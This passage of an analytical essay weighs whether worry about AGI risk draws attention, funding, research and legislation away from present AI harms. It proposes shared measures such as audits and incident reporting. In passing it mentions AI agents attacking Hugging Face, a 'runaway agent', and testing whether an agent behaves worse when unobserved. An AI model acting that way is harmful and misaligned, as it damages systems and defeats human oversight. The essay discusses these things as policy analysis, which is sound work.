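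These experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage may work differently. A person can also rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether worry about AGI diverts funding and regulators' attention from present harms.

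Events in 2023 fit the experiments fairly well. After that spring's warnings about extinction, Google searches for most of the best-known AI ethics organisations rose, and critics of AGI talk such as Bender and Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster than before. Copyright may have been an exception, since people searched for it somewhat less when they searched more for existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. But ChatGPT had already increased interest in all AI topics, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the warnings.

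Warnings about extinction may not even be a good way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Three messages per theme is very few, and one strange message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. The test was also in October 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so warnings about losing control may be more persuasive now.

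Trippenbach and colleagues want more public pressure for rules against catastrophic risks, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. If campaigners take this advice, fear of AGI will bring more attention to present harms. They also cite an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which found that the public ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Worries about AGI and about AI's present harms may therefore be competing with those subjects more than with each other.

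### Money

Loi and colleagues argue that existential risk gets far too much of the money. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety research. That figure comes from a 2023 overview and excludes later funding. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that the foundation has granted $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

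Work on present harms has large donors too. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised it more than $200 million. Two years later Humanity AI, another group of ten foundations, announced $500 million over five years. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $10 million in grants for projects on education, work and culture led by the people AI affects. The McGovern Foundation has committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations.

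These totals aren't a fair comparison, because "public-interest AI" often means building AI tools instead of looking for harm. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that AI projects in poorer countries get $350 million to $600 million a year from about a dozen institutions. As far as its authors know, none of these institutions requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

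Following the same recipient over time is a better way to see whether one cause is taking money from the other. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the wave of warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so this shows only that the money didn't stop immediately.

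It also matters what donors would otherwise fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that effective altruists favour AI safety and global health. If one of them decides against funding research on AI takeovers, the money may well go to malaria nets and probably won't go to a study of biased hiring software.

Crowding out is more plausible inside AI companies, where both kinds of work come out of the same budget. Loi and colleagues looked at jobs Anthropic and OpenAI advertised in late August 2025 and saw fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on dangers the researchers consider speculative. But they didn't publish a count, and a few days' advertisements are a poor guide to what existing staff do.

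The imbalance could soon grow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. The Associated Press put the company's value after its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, so the 5% was worth about $87 billion. If 1% of that sum went to existential safety, it would be more than two and a half times the $336 million that worried Loi and colleagues.

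Funding for work on AGI risk can draw attention from present harms even if nobody cuts a grant. Young researchers may go where the jobs are, and politicians may hear mostly from the side with more staff. Money can also buy coverage. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for reporting on AI. Distraction through funding is a more serious concern than distraction through headlines, but the evidence so far is too old to test whether it is happening. Stan adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on those companies' share prices.

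### Research

If AGI were taking over research on AI's dangers, safety papers should be mostly about extinction, and papers on ethics should be getting scarce.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 safety papers by the type of risk they addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy or unusual data, as when a blurred photograph confuses a program that recognises faces. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. The review is good evidence that AI safety is a broad field. But it probably understates how much of the field is about AGI, because the search ended in November 2023 and mostly covered peer-reviewed work, while people who fear extinction publish a lot on online forums.

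Ethics papers aren't scarce either. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. The safety and ethics counts are close partly because two of the conferences specialise in ethics.

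Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also counted the co-author links needed to connect each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

Some of their other results are less striking than they sound. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the link is fragile. But the figure was 86.4% with random labels, so most co-authorship networks of this shape would look fragile. The two fields also don't seem closed to each other, since 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both.

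In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's field. They had a language model score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and themselves checked 272 of the scores. Of the papers, 95.4% didn't engage with the other field in any depth. Fifty-nine made a serious attempt to join the two fields' concerns, while 32 mostly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field.

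Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define this disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems unfair to many of the papers. Someone writing about blurred X-rays has no particular reason to discuss racial bias or loss of control.

Two fields can also work separately without one drawing attention from the other. Cardiologists rarely write papers with dermatologists, but that doesn't mean heart disease draws attention from skin disease. Separation may still lead researchers to reinvent methods that the other field already has, and some present harms may get little attention from either side. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that the big companies' initiatives and the technical literature have both neglected addiction to AI and the loss of skills.

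### Legislation

Worry about AGI could do the most damage in parliaments, where time is limited and debating it could leave less for present harms. But governments that have acted on either AGI risks or present harms have usually acted on both.

| Government | On the most powerful models | On present harms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Biden's 2023 executive order | Developers had to report safety tests | Measures on bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs |
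| European Union, AI Act of 2024 | Developers must assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control | Bans on uses such as social scoring, and rules for AI in hiring and credit |
| California, 2025 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide |
| New York, 2025 | Similar duties for large developers | Similar duties for companion chatbots |

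Loi and colleagues suspect a less visible influence. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. That is a reason to ask who pays for political advice, but only one of the nine AI forums the four senators held in 2023 was mainly about alignment and doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

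Governments have sometimes moved to delay or block rules on AI's present harms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for AI in areas such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, after the duties for the most powerful models had already begun. Its reasons were missing technical standards and the burden on business, not a greater fear of AGI. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have limited how employers use AI to discipline and dismiss workers, but he had also vetoed a strict bill on catastrophic risks a year earlier.

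Britain offers better evidence for the distraction claim. At its AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to catastrophe, and one was about harm to society. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had openly dropped one concern to concentrate on others, though these included crime and national security as well as loss of control.

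In the United States, people worried about either kind of harm have more to fear from opponents of regulation than from each other. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he ended its measures on both bias and dangerous models. Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said he was wrong. He thinks the two camps have often helped each other politically since 2023, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

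The pattern could still change. The White House accord and the Sanders-Casar bill both focus on superintelligence, but neither has yet taken the place of a law on present harms.

### Measures that serve both concerns

An outside auditor with proper access to a company's models could check whether a hiring program marks down women and whether an agent behaves worse when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. Both tests require the company to give access to people it doesn't control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields doubt what existing tests establish, and suggest that the two groups work out together what a good result would prove. Foundations could help by funding AI projects only if someone independent evaluates them.

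Incident reporting could also help with both present harms and the risks of AGI. Staff noticed warning signs before both the Minab strike and the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who could have acted on them either didn't see them or didn't realise how serious they were. The EU's AI Act has a single definition of a "serious incident" that covers deaths, damage to infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so the same reporting system can handle a discriminatory program and a runaway agent.

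Liability works better for present harms than for the worst cases. A company that has to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to supervise them, which could also prevent some of the carelessness behind the July attack. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid $10 trillion of damage than $1 trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or be sued. Rules that apply before an accident therefore matter more for the worst cases.

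Roytburg and Miller would also like the fields to share tests and methods. For instance, a single test might require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Techniques that safety researchers developed for examining a model's internal workings could help auditors find the source of a bias. Roytburg and Miller also want conferences where reviewers from both fields judge the papers.

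Campaigners have also begun to cooperate. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". One of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on the risk of human extinction for years.

### Where the two concerns conflict

A safeguard against one harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have made models biased against marginalised groups. A filter that blocks slurs, for example, may also block people describing abuse they have received. They also cite a proof that training a model both to resist attacks and to protect the privacy of the people in its data is harder than doing either alone. Monitoring an AI agent can also put privacy at risk, because a complete record of what it did for someone may contain that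 person's medical or financial details.

The hardest conflict is over open models, which anyone can download and change. Many people who worry about present harms want more of them, because outsiders can study them and their use isn't controlled by a few companies. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Grants* (2026) gives priority to projects that use open models over closed ones. People who worry about catastrophe often want to restrict the most capable open models, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Companies could partly satisfy both groups by giving researchers early access to closed models, but they could still refuse access to their critics.
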